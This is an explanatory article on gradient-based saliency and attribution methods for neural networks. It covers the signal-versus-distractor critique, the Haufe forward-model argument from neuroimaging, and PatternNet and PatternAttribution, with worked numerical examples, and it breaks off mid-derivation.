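# Input-shift invariance and the signal-versus-distractor critique of gradient attribution

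## What do saliency and attribution maps compute?

An image-recognition network takes in many thousands of pixel values and returns a score for each kind of object it can name, but these scores don't show which pixels mattered. Saliency maps are meant to show this. A saliency map is any display that gives each input feature, such as a pixel, a score for its importance to the model's output. An attribution is a stricter kind of saliency map, whose scores should divide the output value among the input features. For example, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, produced attributions for a network that grades diabetic eye disease, so that a retina specialist could see which marks in a photograph led to the grade.

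In 2016 and 2017, overlapping groups at TU Berlin and Google Brain raised two objections to the most widely used maps, and both objections depend on details of the arithmetic. The first is that a network's weights and gradients largely show how it cancels irrelevant variation in the data, rather than where the signal lies. The second is that adding a constant to every input changes many of the maps, even when the network is adjusted to keep its outputs the same.

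### Weights, biases and gradients

The networks at issue consist mostly of one kind of unit. Unit $j$ takes the activations $x_i$ of the layer beneath it, multiplies each by a weight $w_{ij}$, adds a bias $b_j$, and passes the sum through a rectifier, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

$$z_j = \sum_i w_{ij}x_i + b_j, \qquad x_j = \max(0, z_j).$$

Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed. A ReLU network consists of layers of these units, and its last layer outputs a score $S(x)$ for the class of interest.

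The gradient of $S$ with respect to the input is the list of partial derivatives $\partial S/\partial x_i$, one per feature. Each measures how fast the score changes when that feature alone changes by a tiny amount. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write each derivative as a sum over all paths from the feature to the output, where each path contributes the product of the weights and ReLU slopes along it. A ReLU has slope 1 when its input is positive and 0 when it is negative, so only paths through active units contribute. For small changes that leave the same units active, the network is therefore exactly a linear function with the gradient as its weight vector, which is why an argument about linear models can be relevant to deep ones. The biases affect the gradient only by helping to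 determine which units are active.

### Maps of sensitivity

The simplest method displays the gradient itself. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave each pixel the absolute value of the score's derivative with respect to that pixel, taking the largest value across the three colour channels. Pixels with high values are those that need the least change to move the score the most. The authors motivated this with the linear model $S(x) = w^Tx + b$, where, they said, the size of a weight clearly defines the importance of its pixel. The first objection is that this premise is false. The maps still carried some information about where objects are. Combined with colour segmentation, they located objects in a 2013 competition with an error of 46.4 per cent. The winning system, which, unlike theirs, was trained on marked object positions, had an error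 of 29.9 per cent.

Gradient maps look speckled, and Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivatives fluctuate sharply between images that no human could tell apart. Their remedy averages the map $M$ over $n$ noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

Averaging the gradient maps of noisy copies of an image gives the average sensitivity in a neighbourhood of that image. Noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked well, and using more than 50 copies changed the map little. Smilkov and colleagues conceded that the speckle in unsmoothed maps might accurately reflect what the network does, in which case smoothing would hide real information.

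A second weakness is saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues give the one-variable network $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. Its output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays constant. The gradient at $x = 2$ is therefore zero, so the input gets an attribution of zero even though changing it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

### Methods that divide up the output

Gradient times input multiplies each feature by its derivative, $x_i \cdot \partial S/\partial x_i$. In a linear model, this is the feature's term in the sum. Ancona and colleagues illustrate how it differs from the gradient with a forecast of capital from two investments, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The gradient ranks the second investment far above the first. But if someone put 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, the first accounts for 1,050 of the final capital and the second for 100. Both rankings are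 correct, because the gradient measures the effect of investing one more unit, while the product measures the contribution of the money already invested. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black has the value 0, the product assigns zero to every pixel of a black ball on a white background, however much the classifier relies on the ball.

Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, deals with saturation by looking at more than one point. The user picks a baseline $x'$, the reference input against which the method measures each feature's contribution. For images they suggest an all-black picture, for text an all-zero vector. The method then averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input and multiplies by the distance each feature has moved:

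$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the saturating example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. It averages one half over a distance of 2, so the input gets an attribution of 1, which equals the whole change in the output. In practice, 20 to 300 steps along the line approximate the integral to within 5 per cent.

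Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through the layers instead. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, call the output value "relevance" and hand it down so that the total should stay the same from layer to layer. Under the basic rule, which later papers call the z-rule, unit $j$ passes to its input $i$ the fraction of relevance that matches $i$'s part in the sum $z_j$:

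$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}R_j.$$

Each lower unit adds up what it receives, and a pixel's final score is its share of the output. Because $z_j$ includes the bias, a fraction $b_j/z_j$ of unit $j$'s score goes to the bias and does not appear in the map, unless one spreads it over the inputs.

For ReLU networks, the whole procedure is equivalent to gradient times input. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) proved this in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, working from the output layer down and treating each bias as the weight on an extra input fixed at 1. The relevance of an active output unit equals its activation, $z_j$, which cancels with the $z_j$ in the denominator and leaves $w_{ij}x_i$, a derivative times an activation. The same cancellation happens at each layer below, and the derivatives multiply by the chain rule to give $x_i \cdot \partial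 S/\partial x_i$ at the pixels. Ancona and colleagues reached the same result another way and found that it doesn't hold for smooth units whose output is not zero at $z = 0$, such as the sigmoid, because the ratios can become enormous and concentrate the relevance on a few features.

Deep Taylor decomposition generalises LRP. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, approximate each unit's relevance by a first-order expansion around a root point, an input to that unit at which its relevance is zero. The root point does for one unit what the baseline does for the whole network. For a unit with weight vector $w$, no separate bias and root point $x_0$, the relevance $R$ splits into

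$$\frac{w \odot (x - x_0)}{w^T x}\,R,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Each input's score is what it contributes beyond its value at the root point.

The choice of root point can change whether an input counts for or against the output, even when the unit and the data stay the same. Suppose a unit has weights $(3, -1)$ and input $(2, 1)$, so that its output is 5. With the root point at zero, the formula reduces to the z-rule, and the two inputs receive 6 and −1. If the root point is instead the nearest point where the output is zero, which is $(0.5, 1.5)$, the inputs receive 4.5 and 0.5. These values are proportional to the squared weights, so Montavon and colleagues call this the $w^2$-rule. Both pairs add up to 5, but the sign of the second input's attribution has changed.

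### Methods that project a unit back into the image

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, 2013) introduced DeConvNet to reveal the input stimuli that excite a given feature map, which is a grid of units that apply the same weights at different positions in the image. DeConvNet sends a signal from the chosen unit back through the weights, much as the gradient computation does, but it handles ReLUs differently. The gradient computation lets the signal through a ReLU only if the ReLU was active on the forward pass, while DeConvNet ignores the forward pass and lets the signal through only if the signal itself is positive. Guided Backprop, proposed in *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014), requires both conditions.

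| Value entering the ReLU on the forward pass | Signal coming back | Gradient passes | DeConvNet passes | Guided Backprop passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DeconvNet and Guided Backprop each produce a picture meant to show the features that pushed a unit up. Guided Backprop's pictures are notably crisp, but both methods discard negative signals and so can miss features that lower the output. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$ to show this. Raising $x_2$ can lower the output, yet both methods give $x_2$ a score of zero for every input. The methods differ from the plain gradient only at ReLUs, so in a purely linear model both return the plain gradient.

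### Three groups

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, sort these methods into three groups. Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to changes in the input. Signal methods, such as DeConvNet and Guided Backprop, are meant to isolate the input pattern that activated units in higher layers. Attribution methods, such as gradient times input, integrated gradients and deep Taylor decomposition (of which LRP is a special case), decompose the output value. SmoothGrad can be wrapped around any of them.

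The grouping comes from *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017), which ties it to a distinction between the signal in the data and the distractor, the part that carries no information about the output and that the network must cancel. According to the paper, a gradient shows how the network extracts the signal, a signal method shows what the network extracted, and an attribution shows how much each component of the signal contributed. The paper therefore compares maps only within a group. It groups methods by their purpose, and its objection is that several methods don't achieve that purpose. For example, it classes DeConvNet as a signal method, although on a linear model DeConvNet returns the gradient.

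### Axioms in place of a right answer

It is hard to tell whether a saliency or attribution map is correct. As Kindermans and colleagues observe in their 2017 paper on input shifts, knowing the true answer would require full knowledge of how the model reaches its decision, and people want the map because they lack that knowledge. One indirect test is to alter the top-ranked pixels and measure how far the score falls, but it may fall only because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. Another is to measure how much of the map lies inside a box that a person has drawn around the object, but a network may legitimately use the surroundings, such as the leaf under a cabbage butterfly. Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could separate a bad map from a badly behaved model, so they turned to axioms, which are properties that any acceptable method should have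 for every network.

Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the output, or to its difference from the output at the baseline:

$$\sum_i A_i(x) = S(x) - S(x').$$

Integrated gradients satisfies the completeness axiom by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Gradient times input satisfies it only when the bias terms contribute nothing. The axiom gives the scores a unit of measurement, but a map can satisfy it without being sensible. Montavon and colleagues note that the scores still sum to the output if it is spread evenly over all pixels or assigned entirely to the first one.

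Implementation invariance requires that two networks that give the same output for every input also receive the same attributions. Training may produce either of two sets of weights that compute the same function, and Sundararajan and colleagues thought it undesirable for the attributions to depend on which one it produced. Gradients meet this requirement because they depend only on the function. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad among the methods that meet it and LRP among those that do not.

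The verdict on LRP needs a qualification, because on ReLU networks the z-rule equals gradient times input, which cannot differ between networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the network above with $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$, which computes the same function. At the input $(3, 1)$ both output 1. If the biases keep their shares, the z-rule assigns 3 to $x_1$ and −1 to $x_2$ in both networks. If the biases' shares are instead spread over the inputs in proportion to the inputs' terms, the attributions are 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network and 2 and −1 in the second. The failure therefore comes from how the bias is handled, and the bias is also what one adjusts to compensate for an input shift.

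Adding a few further axioms leaves integrated gradients along the straight line as the only method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that such uniqueness results depend on fixing the class of attributions and the path in advance. They also don't determine the baseline.

### The papers behind the two objections

The distractor objection came first. Pieter-Jan Kindermans, Kristof Schütt, Klaus-Robert Müller and Sven Dähne, all then at TU Berlin, made it in the short 2016 NIPS (now NeurIPS) workshop abstract that contains the z-rule proof. They took the idea from neuroimaging, where researchers already knew that the weights of a linear model can be misleading.

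In May 2017 the same four researchers, with Maximilian Alber, Dumitru Erhan and Been Kim, released a fuller paper, *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*. It proposes two remedies, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which estimate the signal from the data, and it was a poster at ICLR 2018. The paper on input shifts followed in November 2017, again for a NIPS workshop, and a later version appeared as a book chapter in 2019. Sara Hooker and Julius Adebayo joined everyone from the PatternNet paper except Müller in writing it. It adds an axiom called input invariance, which requires a saliency method to respond to a transformation of the input only as the model does.

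Some of the critics had helped develop the methods they criticised. Müller co-wrote the original papers on LRP and deep Taylor decomposition, and Kim co-wrote the SmoothGrad paper. The shift paper also thanks Sundararajan, Taly and Montavon for their comments.

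## Why do a linear model's weights not show where its signal lies?

Simonyan and colleagues justified gradient maps with a linear model, in which they took the size of a weight to be the importance of its pixel. In the PatternNet paper, Kindermans and colleagues answer with a linear model that has only two input features. Each input is the sum of a signal and a distractor:

$$x = a_s y + a_d\,\varepsilon, \qquad a_s = (1, 0), \quad a_d = (1, 1).$$

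Here $y$ is a number between −1 and 1 that the model has to recover, and $\varepsilon$ is a random number unrelated to $y$. The first feature is $y + \varepsilon$ and the second is $\varepsilon$, so both contain the distractor $\varepsilon$ but only the first contains the signal $y$.

A linear model with weights $w$ outputs $w^Tx = (w^Ta_s)\,y + (w^Ta_d)\,\varepsilon$. This equals $y$ for every value of $\varepsilon$ only if $w^Ta_s = 1$ and $w^Ta_d = 0$. The only solution is $w = (1, -1)$, which subtracts the second feature from the first. The two weights have equal magnitude, although the second feature on its own carries no information about $y$. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable because it improves the prediction only by cancelling noise in another feature.

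Suppose that $y = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 2$. The input is then $(2.5, 2)$ and the output is $0.5$. Gradient times input gives $(2.5, -2)$, and so does integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. These scores are a sum of two parts, one from the signal and one from the distractor:

$$w \odot x = w \odot a_s y + w \odot a_d\,\varepsilon = (0.5,\, 0) + (2,\, -2).$$

The distractor's contributions, 2 and −2, sum to zero, so the attribution still satisfies completeness. But a map displays each feature separately, so it shows both values, which are much larger than the 0.5 that the signal contributes.

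If the second feature instead picks up the distractor at half strength, so that $a_d = (1, 0.5)$, the model must subtract twice that feature to cancel the distractor in the first. The weights become $(1, -2)$. The second feature now has the larger weight in magnitude, even though it contains no signal and the signal has not changed.

| | $a_d = (1, 1)$ | $a_d = (1, 0.5)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Input at $y = 0.5$, $\varepsilon = 2$ | (2.5, 2) | (2.5, 1) |
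| Weights, which are also the gradient | (1, −1) | (1, −2) |
| Gradient times input | (2.5, −2) | (2.5, −2) |
| Deep Taylor decomposition, $w^2$-rule | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.1, 0.4) |
| The signal's contribution | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |

The signal's direction can change without changing the weights. If the distractor stays the same but $a_s$ is $(0, -1)$ instead of $(1, 0)$, the first feature is $\varepsilon$ and the second is $\varepsilon - y$. Subtracting the second from the first still gives $y$, so the right weights are again $(1, -1)$. The weights alone therefore cannot show whether the signal lies wholly in the first feature or wholly in the second, which is why Kindermans and colleagues conclude that one has to learn the signal's direction from data.

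### Estimating the pattern

They call $w$ the filter, since it extracts the output from the data, and $a_s$ the pattern, the direction in which the data change when the output changes. To estimate the pattern, assume that the signal in an input is proportional to the model's output $y = w^Tx$, so that the signal is $a\,y$ for some fixed vector $a$. Whatever is left over, $x - a\,y$, should be distractor. It should contain no information about $y$, and in particular should not covary with it:

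$$\mathrm{cov}[x - a\,y,\; y] = \mathrm{cov}[x, y] - a\,\mathrm{var}(y) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[x, y]}{\mathrm{var}(y)}.$$

In the example, the first feature's covariance with $y$ is $\mathrm{cov}[y + \varepsilon, y] = \mathrm{var}(y)$, and the second's is $\mathrm{cov}[\varepsilon, y] = 0$. The formula therefore gives the true pattern, $a = (1, 0)$, under either distractor. If the signal lies in the second feature instead, the formula gives $(0, -1)$. Multiplying the pattern by the output and the weights yields the attribution $(0.5, 0)$. The calculation needs a sample of inputs but no labels, because $y$ is the model's own output. It assumes that signal and output are linearly related, and Kindermans and colleagues modify the estimator for ReLU units.

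### When the weights do follow the signal

The weights do show where the signal lies when there is no shared distractor and each feature has independent Gaussian noise with the same variance $\sigma^2$. One feature's noise then can't be used to cancel another's. The noise adds $\sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the variance of the output, so the best filter is the shortest one that satisfies $w^Ta_s = 1$, and it points along the signal. In the example, any weights of the form $(1, c)$ would recover $y$ on average, and the shortest are $(1, 0)$. Simonyan and colleagues' premise is correct for data like these.

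Real data presumably contain both kinds of noise. If the distractor $\varepsilon$ has variance $\tau^2$ and each feature also has independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the best filter for the original example points along

$$\left(1,\; -\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\right).$$

When the distractor dominates, the second weight is close to −1. It is −0.5 when the two variances are equal, and it approaches zero as the independent noise dominates. How far a model's weights diverge from its signal therefore depends on the data and has to be measured. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports this measurement for 150 linear classifiers trained on the internal activations of two language models. The median cosine between weight vector and pattern was only 0.30 for one model and 0.23 for the other, where 1 would mean the same direction.

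### Surgeons and brain-computer interfaces

Neuroimaging researchers often train a classifier on brain recordings and then read its weights as a map of the brain. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned against this in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* by contrasting two uses. A surgeon removing brain tissue needs to know where a function is located. A brain-computer interface for a paralysed patient only has to decode the patient's brain state accurately, whichever electrodes it relies on. Weights that work well for the interface could mislead the surgeon, because they can be large at a site that has nothing to do with the function and small at a site involved in it.

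The two users need different models. A forward model describes how hidden sources $s$ produce the recordings, $x = As + \epsilon$, where the columns of $A$ are called patterns. A backward model estimates the sources from the recordings, $\hat s = W^Tx$, where the columns of $W$ are called filters. Every classifier is a backward model. For electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp, the linear forward model is also physically justified, because the contributions of different brain areas add up at each electrode.

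Haufe and colleagues proved that each linear backward model has exactly one corresponding forward model, provided that the leftover noise $\epsilon$ is uncorrelated with the extracted sources. The formula takes two steps to derive. Take all variables to have mean zero, multiply $x = A\hat s + \epsilon$ by $\hat s^T$ and average over the data. The noise term vanishes, which leaves $\mathrm{E}[x\hat s^T] = A\Sigma_{\hat s}$, where $\Sigma_{\hat s}$ is the covariance matrix of the sources. Since $\hat s = W^Tx$, the left-hand side is $\Sigma_x W$, and so

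$$A = \Sigma_x W \Sigma_{\hat s}^{-1}.$$

With a single output, this is the covariance formula above. It implies that one can read the weights directly only when multiplying by $\Sigma_x$ changes the length of $w$ but not its direction, as it does when the features are uncorrelated and equally variable. According to Haufe and colleagues, real brain recordings hardly ever have uncorrelated channels.

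A suppressor's weight can be positive. In one of the paper's examples, two classes of recording have different averages on channel 1 but the same average on channel 2. Channel 1 alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and channel 2 has a correlation of 0.04. But the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, so adding the channels cancels some of it. The best linear classifier uses weights proportional to $(1, 2)$ and reaches a correlation of 0.92. Someone who read these weights as a map would conclude that channel 2 mattered twice as much as channel 1, and in the same direction. The same problem can arise across time. A classifier that detects the brain's response to a stimulus may subtract the activity just before the stimulus, and so give a large weight to an interval in which there was no response yet.

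A simulation tested how closely a linear classifier's weights match the true pattern of the signal. It used 100 datasets of 1,000 recordings each on a grid of 64 channels. The signal made up 10 per cent of the data, a distractor 60 per cent and random noise the other 30. Signal and distractor overlapped in one corner of the grid, and the distractor also occupied a second corner without signal. The weights of plain logistic regression had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern. The correlation rose to 0.65 with a penalty that favours sparse weights and 0.76 with one that favours small weights, but all three classifiers put large weights on the corner without signal. Those weights were so stable across datasets that a significance test would have found them significant. The patterns computed from the same classifiers had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true pattern.

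Sparsity penalties are a common way to make a model easier to read, but Haufe and colleagues argue that they don't solve the problem. A filter with few non-zero weights can extract a source that is present in every channel, and a source confined to one channel may need a filter that uses them all. Sparse weights can also miss signal. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) point out in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* that when two measurement sites contain the same signal, a sparse model may arbitrarily choose one and give the other a weight of zero. Writing independently of Haufe and colleagues, they agree with them about suppressors, and note that weight maps are unproblematic when only one site contains signal and the noise is independent. As a simple remedy, they suggest interpreting how accurately a model decodes from a given brain region rather than interpreting its weights.

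Nobody knows the true pattern in real recordings, but EEG allows an indirect check. Haufe and colleagues extracted five components of the alpha rhythm from a volunteer resting with his eyes closed. They then measured how well a single electrical source inside the head could reproduce each component's pattern map and filter map. The best sources reproduced the patterns with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.27 to 0.56 for the filters. The sources fitted to the patterns lay in motor and visual areas known to generate such rhythms. All five filters had their largest weights over the centre of the head, even though three of the components came from the back.

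If a filter extracts its source badly, noise remains in its output, and the converted pattern includes channels that contain only that noise. Haufe and colleagues therefore advise checking a model's accuracy before interpreting its pattern. A pattern also cannot separate processes that occur together. If the covariance of $\varepsilon$ with $y$ in the two-feature example were half the variance of $y$, the formula would give $(1.5, 0.5)$, with a nonzero entry for the second feature. Haufe and colleagues don't regard this as an error, because that feature would then be statistically related to $y$.

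For a model fitted by ordinary least squares, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each channel and the target, which anyone can compute one channel at a time without training a model. Haufe and colleagues accept that in this case the multivariate model improves the prediction but adds nothing to the map.

### How often do signal-free features get large weights?

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, objected that Haufe and colleagues had chosen special cases in which the signal was weak. They tested a wider range by adding an artificial signal to real electrocorticography (ECoG) recordings, which are made with electrodes placed inside the skull and here served as the noise. The recordings came from 38 usable electrodes in one epilepsy patient, who rested for five minutes with eyes closed. The researchers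 cut the recordings into trials, assigned each trial at random to condition A or B, and added a smooth pulse to the A trials. They varied the strength of the pulse from 1 to 8 times the noise level, and the number of channels that received it from 2 to all 38.

They then trained two linear classifiers to distinguish A from B: a support vector machine, which places the boundary where the gap between the classes is widest, and a sparse method that weights whole channels. False positives, meaning highly ranked channels without any added signal, occurred only when the signal was weak, and even then they rarely reached the top ten. Averaged over all settings, the cosine between the support vector machine's weights and the added signal was 0.66 for individual time points and 0.84 for whole channels. Testing each channel separately, which many researchers treat as the ground truth, also produced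 false positives, but it did so when the signal was strong.

The study shows that weights are not always misleading, but it tested them under favourable conditions. The researchers did not vary how strongly the noise was correlated between channels, although shared noise is what gives the second feature its weight in the two-feature example. The choice of classifier also matters. When the signal is much larger than the noise, the widest gap between two classes lies nearly along the signal, so a support vector machine gains little by cancelling noise. False positives were also least likely when the signal was spread over many channels, because few signal-free channels remained to be ranked highly. In real ECoG recordings, however, the researchers estimate that typically only 2 to 20 per cent of channels respond selectively to a given condition. They concede that it is hard to know which of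 their settings a real dataset resembles.

The patterns were more reliable than the weights in a much larger set of real data. *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability* (2023) examined regression models that predict people's cognitive, personality and mental health scores from brain connectivity, and tested whether two halves of a sample would yield the same map. Even with 2,600 participants, the raw weights were unreliable. Converting them with Haufe and colleagues' formula raised the reliability to 0.75 for cognitive measures, 0.57 for personality and 0.53 for mental health, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A map that changes with the choice of participants is of little use to a surgeon, though agreement between halves doesn't prove that a map is right, since both could contain the same mistake.

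### Noisy digits

The 2016 workshop abstract by Kindermans and colleagues carried the argument over to neural networks. Sven Dähne had worked on both this abstract and the neuroimaging paper. The abstract assumes that the inputs to each unit follow a forward model,

$$x = a_t s_t + A_n s_n + \epsilon,$$

in which $s_t$ is the quantity the unit detects, $s_n$ is a set of distractors uncorrelated with it, and $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise. The columns of $A_n$ are the directions in which the data can vary without any change in the desired output. As in the two-feature example, the weights must satisfy $w^Ta_t = 1$ and $w^TA_n = 0$. Many weight vectors meet the first condition, and the second selects among them according to the distractors.

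Each rule for LRP or deep Taylor decomposition makes an assumption about the data, because its root point is in effect a guess at the distractor. The z-rule puts the root point at zero and so treats the whole input as signal. The $w^2$-rule assumes that the signal lies along the weights, which in the example puts the root point at $(2.25, 2.25)$, when the true distractor is $(2, 2)$. With the true distractor, the rule would have returned the correct attribution of $(0.5, 0)$. The abstract proposes learning the signal's direction instead, by regressing each of a unit's inputs on the unit's output before the ReLU. The $a^+$-rule variant restricts the learned direction to inputs that are active.

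Kindermans and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, using a network with one hidden layer of 200 ReLU units. They scaled the pixels to lie between 0 and 1 and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation from 0 to 0.8. Without noise, the z-rule's map was very crisp, partly because the rule assigns zero to every black pixel. Noise made those pixels nonzero, and the map deteriorated as the noise increased. The plain gradient map had a speckled background even without noise but changed little as noise was added. The $a^+$-rule was also much less affected than the z-rule, and its map concentrated on the centre of the image, where the digits differ from one another. A variant of the $w^2$-rule also held up, but it assigned positive relevance to the entire image.

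These results support only part of the theory. If the added noise was independent from pixel to pixel, as such noise usually is, it had no structure for the weights to cancel, so the experiment couldn't show distractors turning the weights away from the signal. It does illustrate the other problem in the two-feature example, which is that multiplying the weights by the input carries the input's noise into the map. The maps were also compared by eye, on a handful of digits. On some of them, the $a^+$-rule ranked the black area beside the digit above the digit itself. That could be a fault in the rule, or it could be sensible, because a stroke added there might turn a 4 into a 9. Kindermans and colleagues called the evaluation preliminary and asked for benchmark tasks in which the relevant part of the input is known.

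## How do PatternNet and PatternAttribution estimate the signal?

The covariance formula recovers the signal in the two-feature example because signal and output are proportional by construction. Nobody knows how signal and distractor combine in a photograph, let alone in the inner layers of a network. In the PatternNet paper, Kindermans and colleagues therefore define a way to score signal estimates before they propose their own. For each unit in the network, they look for a signal estimator, a function $S(x)$ that estimates the signal in the unit's input $x$. The residual, $x - S(x)$, estimates the distractor.

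A good estimate should account for the whole output, and the residual should contribute nothing:

$$w^TS(x) = y, \qquad w^T\big(x - S(x)\big) = 0.$$

Since $w^Tx = y$, these conditions are equivalent, and infinitely many estimators meet them: $S(x) = u\,y/(w^Tu)$ works for any direction $u$ with $w^Tu \neq 0$. In the two-feature example, with weights $(1, -1)$, $y = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 2$, the direction $(1, 0)$ gives the true signal, $(0.5, 0)$. The directions $(0, -1)$ and $(1, -1)$ instead give $(0, -0.5)$ and $(0.25, -0.25)$, but the model outputs 0.5 for all three estimates.

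### Searching the residual for leftover signal

To choose between these candidates, Kindermans and colleagues look at what each one leaves behind. If someone can still work out $y$ from the residual, then the estimator has missed some of the signal. Their quality measure is

$$\rho(S) = 1 - \max_v\,\mathrm{corr}\big(w^Tx,\; v^T(x - S(x))\big).$$

Here $v$ is a linear readout, a second weight vector used to recover the output from the residual. Ordinary least-squares regression finds the best $v$. A score of 1 means that no linear readout recovers any of the output, and a score near 0 means that the residual still determines the output almost completely.

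In the example, the direction $(0, -1)$ leaves the residual $(y + \varepsilon,\, y + \varepsilon)$. If $y$ and $\varepsilon$ have equal variance, each component has a correlation of 0.71 with $y$, so $\rho$ is 0.29. The direction $(1, -1)$ leaves $\varepsilon + y/2$ in both features, which gives a $\rho$ of 0.55. Only $(1, 0)$ leaves pure $\varepsilon$, which gives a $\rho$ of 1.

*Learning Explanations from Language Data* (Harbecke, Schwarzenberg and Alt, 2018) points out that the measure evaluates only the residual, not the estimate itself. An estimator that returns the true signal plus $m$ times the distractor, $S_m(x) = s + m\,d$, leaves a residual of $(1-m)\,d$. This residual is still only distractor, so the estimator gets a perfect score however large $m$ is. With $m = 3$, it would estimate the signal in the example as $(6.5, 6)$, when the true signal is $(0.5, 0)$.

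Harbecke and colleagues proposed a new criterion that also rewards an estimate from which the output is easy to recover:

$$\rho'(S) = \max_{v_1}\mathrm{corr}\big(w^Tx,\, v_1^TS(x)\big) - \max_{v_2}\mathrm{corr}\big(w^Tx,\, v_2^T(x - S(x))\big).$$

This does not rule out $S_m$, because $S_m$ satisfies $w^TS(x) = y$. For any such estimate, setting $v_1 = w$ recovers $y$ exactly, so the new first term is always 1 and $\rho'$ equals $\rho$. In practice, a restriction on the estimate's form excludes estimators like $S_m$. If the estimate has to be a fixed direction multiplied by the output, it cannot contain a distractor that varies independently of the output.

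### The identity and the filter

Older methods implicitly use signal estimators. For LRP's z-rule, the estimator is the identity, $S(x) = x$, which is $S_m$ with $m = 1$. It leaves no residual, so it passes the test on $\rho$ trivially, even though it removes no distractor.

DeConvNet, Guided Backprop and the $w^2$-rule all assume that the signal lies along the weights. Scaling this filter-based estimator to satisfy $w^TS(x) = y$ gives $S(x) = w\,y/(w^Tw)$. It is correct only when the distractor is at right angles to the signal, so it fails for the signal $(1, 0)$ and the distractor $(1, 1)$.

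| Estimator | $S(x)$ | Signal at $y = 0.5$, $\varepsilon = 2$ | Residual | $\rho$ for equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | $x$ | (2.5, 2) | (0, 0) | 1, since nothing is left |
| Filter-based | $w\,y/(w^Tw)$ | (0.25, −0.25) | (2.25, 2.25) | 0.55 |
| Linear | $a\,y$ | (0.5, 0) | (2, 2) | 1 |

### The linear estimator

Kindermans and colleagues derive their own estimators by asking what a perfect score requires. The correlation in $\rho$ is zero for every readout $v$ only if no feature of the residual covaries with the output. Because covariances add, this means

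$$\mathrm{cov}[x, y] = \mathrm{cov}[S(x), y].$$

Many functions $S$ satisfy this equation because a covariance only summarizes the data, so estimating the signal requires assuming a form for $S$. The simplest assumption, that the signal is proportional to the output, gives the covariance formula, $a = \mathrm{cov}[x, y]/\mathrm{var}(y)$. The constant input that represents the bias has zero covariance with the output, so its estimated signal is zero.

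### Why a ReLU needs two patterns

A ReLU outputs zero whether its input is −1 or −10, so training pushes the weights to cancel distractors only for inputs that turn the unit on. For other inputs, the weights only have to keep the sum below zero. The signal and distractor can look quite different in these two cases, so a pattern averaged over both may not describe either one well.

Suppose a unit has weights $(1, 0)$, so its value before the ReLU, $y$, is the first feature, and suppose that feature is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The second feature is zero when the first is positive and equals the first when it is negative. The linear pattern over all inputs is $(1, 0.5)$, which is wrong for both groups and leaves a residual of $-|y|/2$ in the second feature. This residual has zero correlation with $y$ over all inputs, so $\rho$ is perfect, yet $y$ can be computed exactly from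 the residual whenever the unit is on.

The two-component estimator uses a separate pattern for each regime:

$$S(x) = \begin{cases} a_+\,w^Tx & \text{if } w^Tx > 0,\\ a_-\,w^Tx & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

To find $a_+$ and $a_-$, write $\mathrm{E}_+$ for an average over the inputs that turn the unit on, $\mathrm{E}_-$ for an average over the rest, and $\pi_+$ for the fraction that turn it on. The covariance then splits into two parts:

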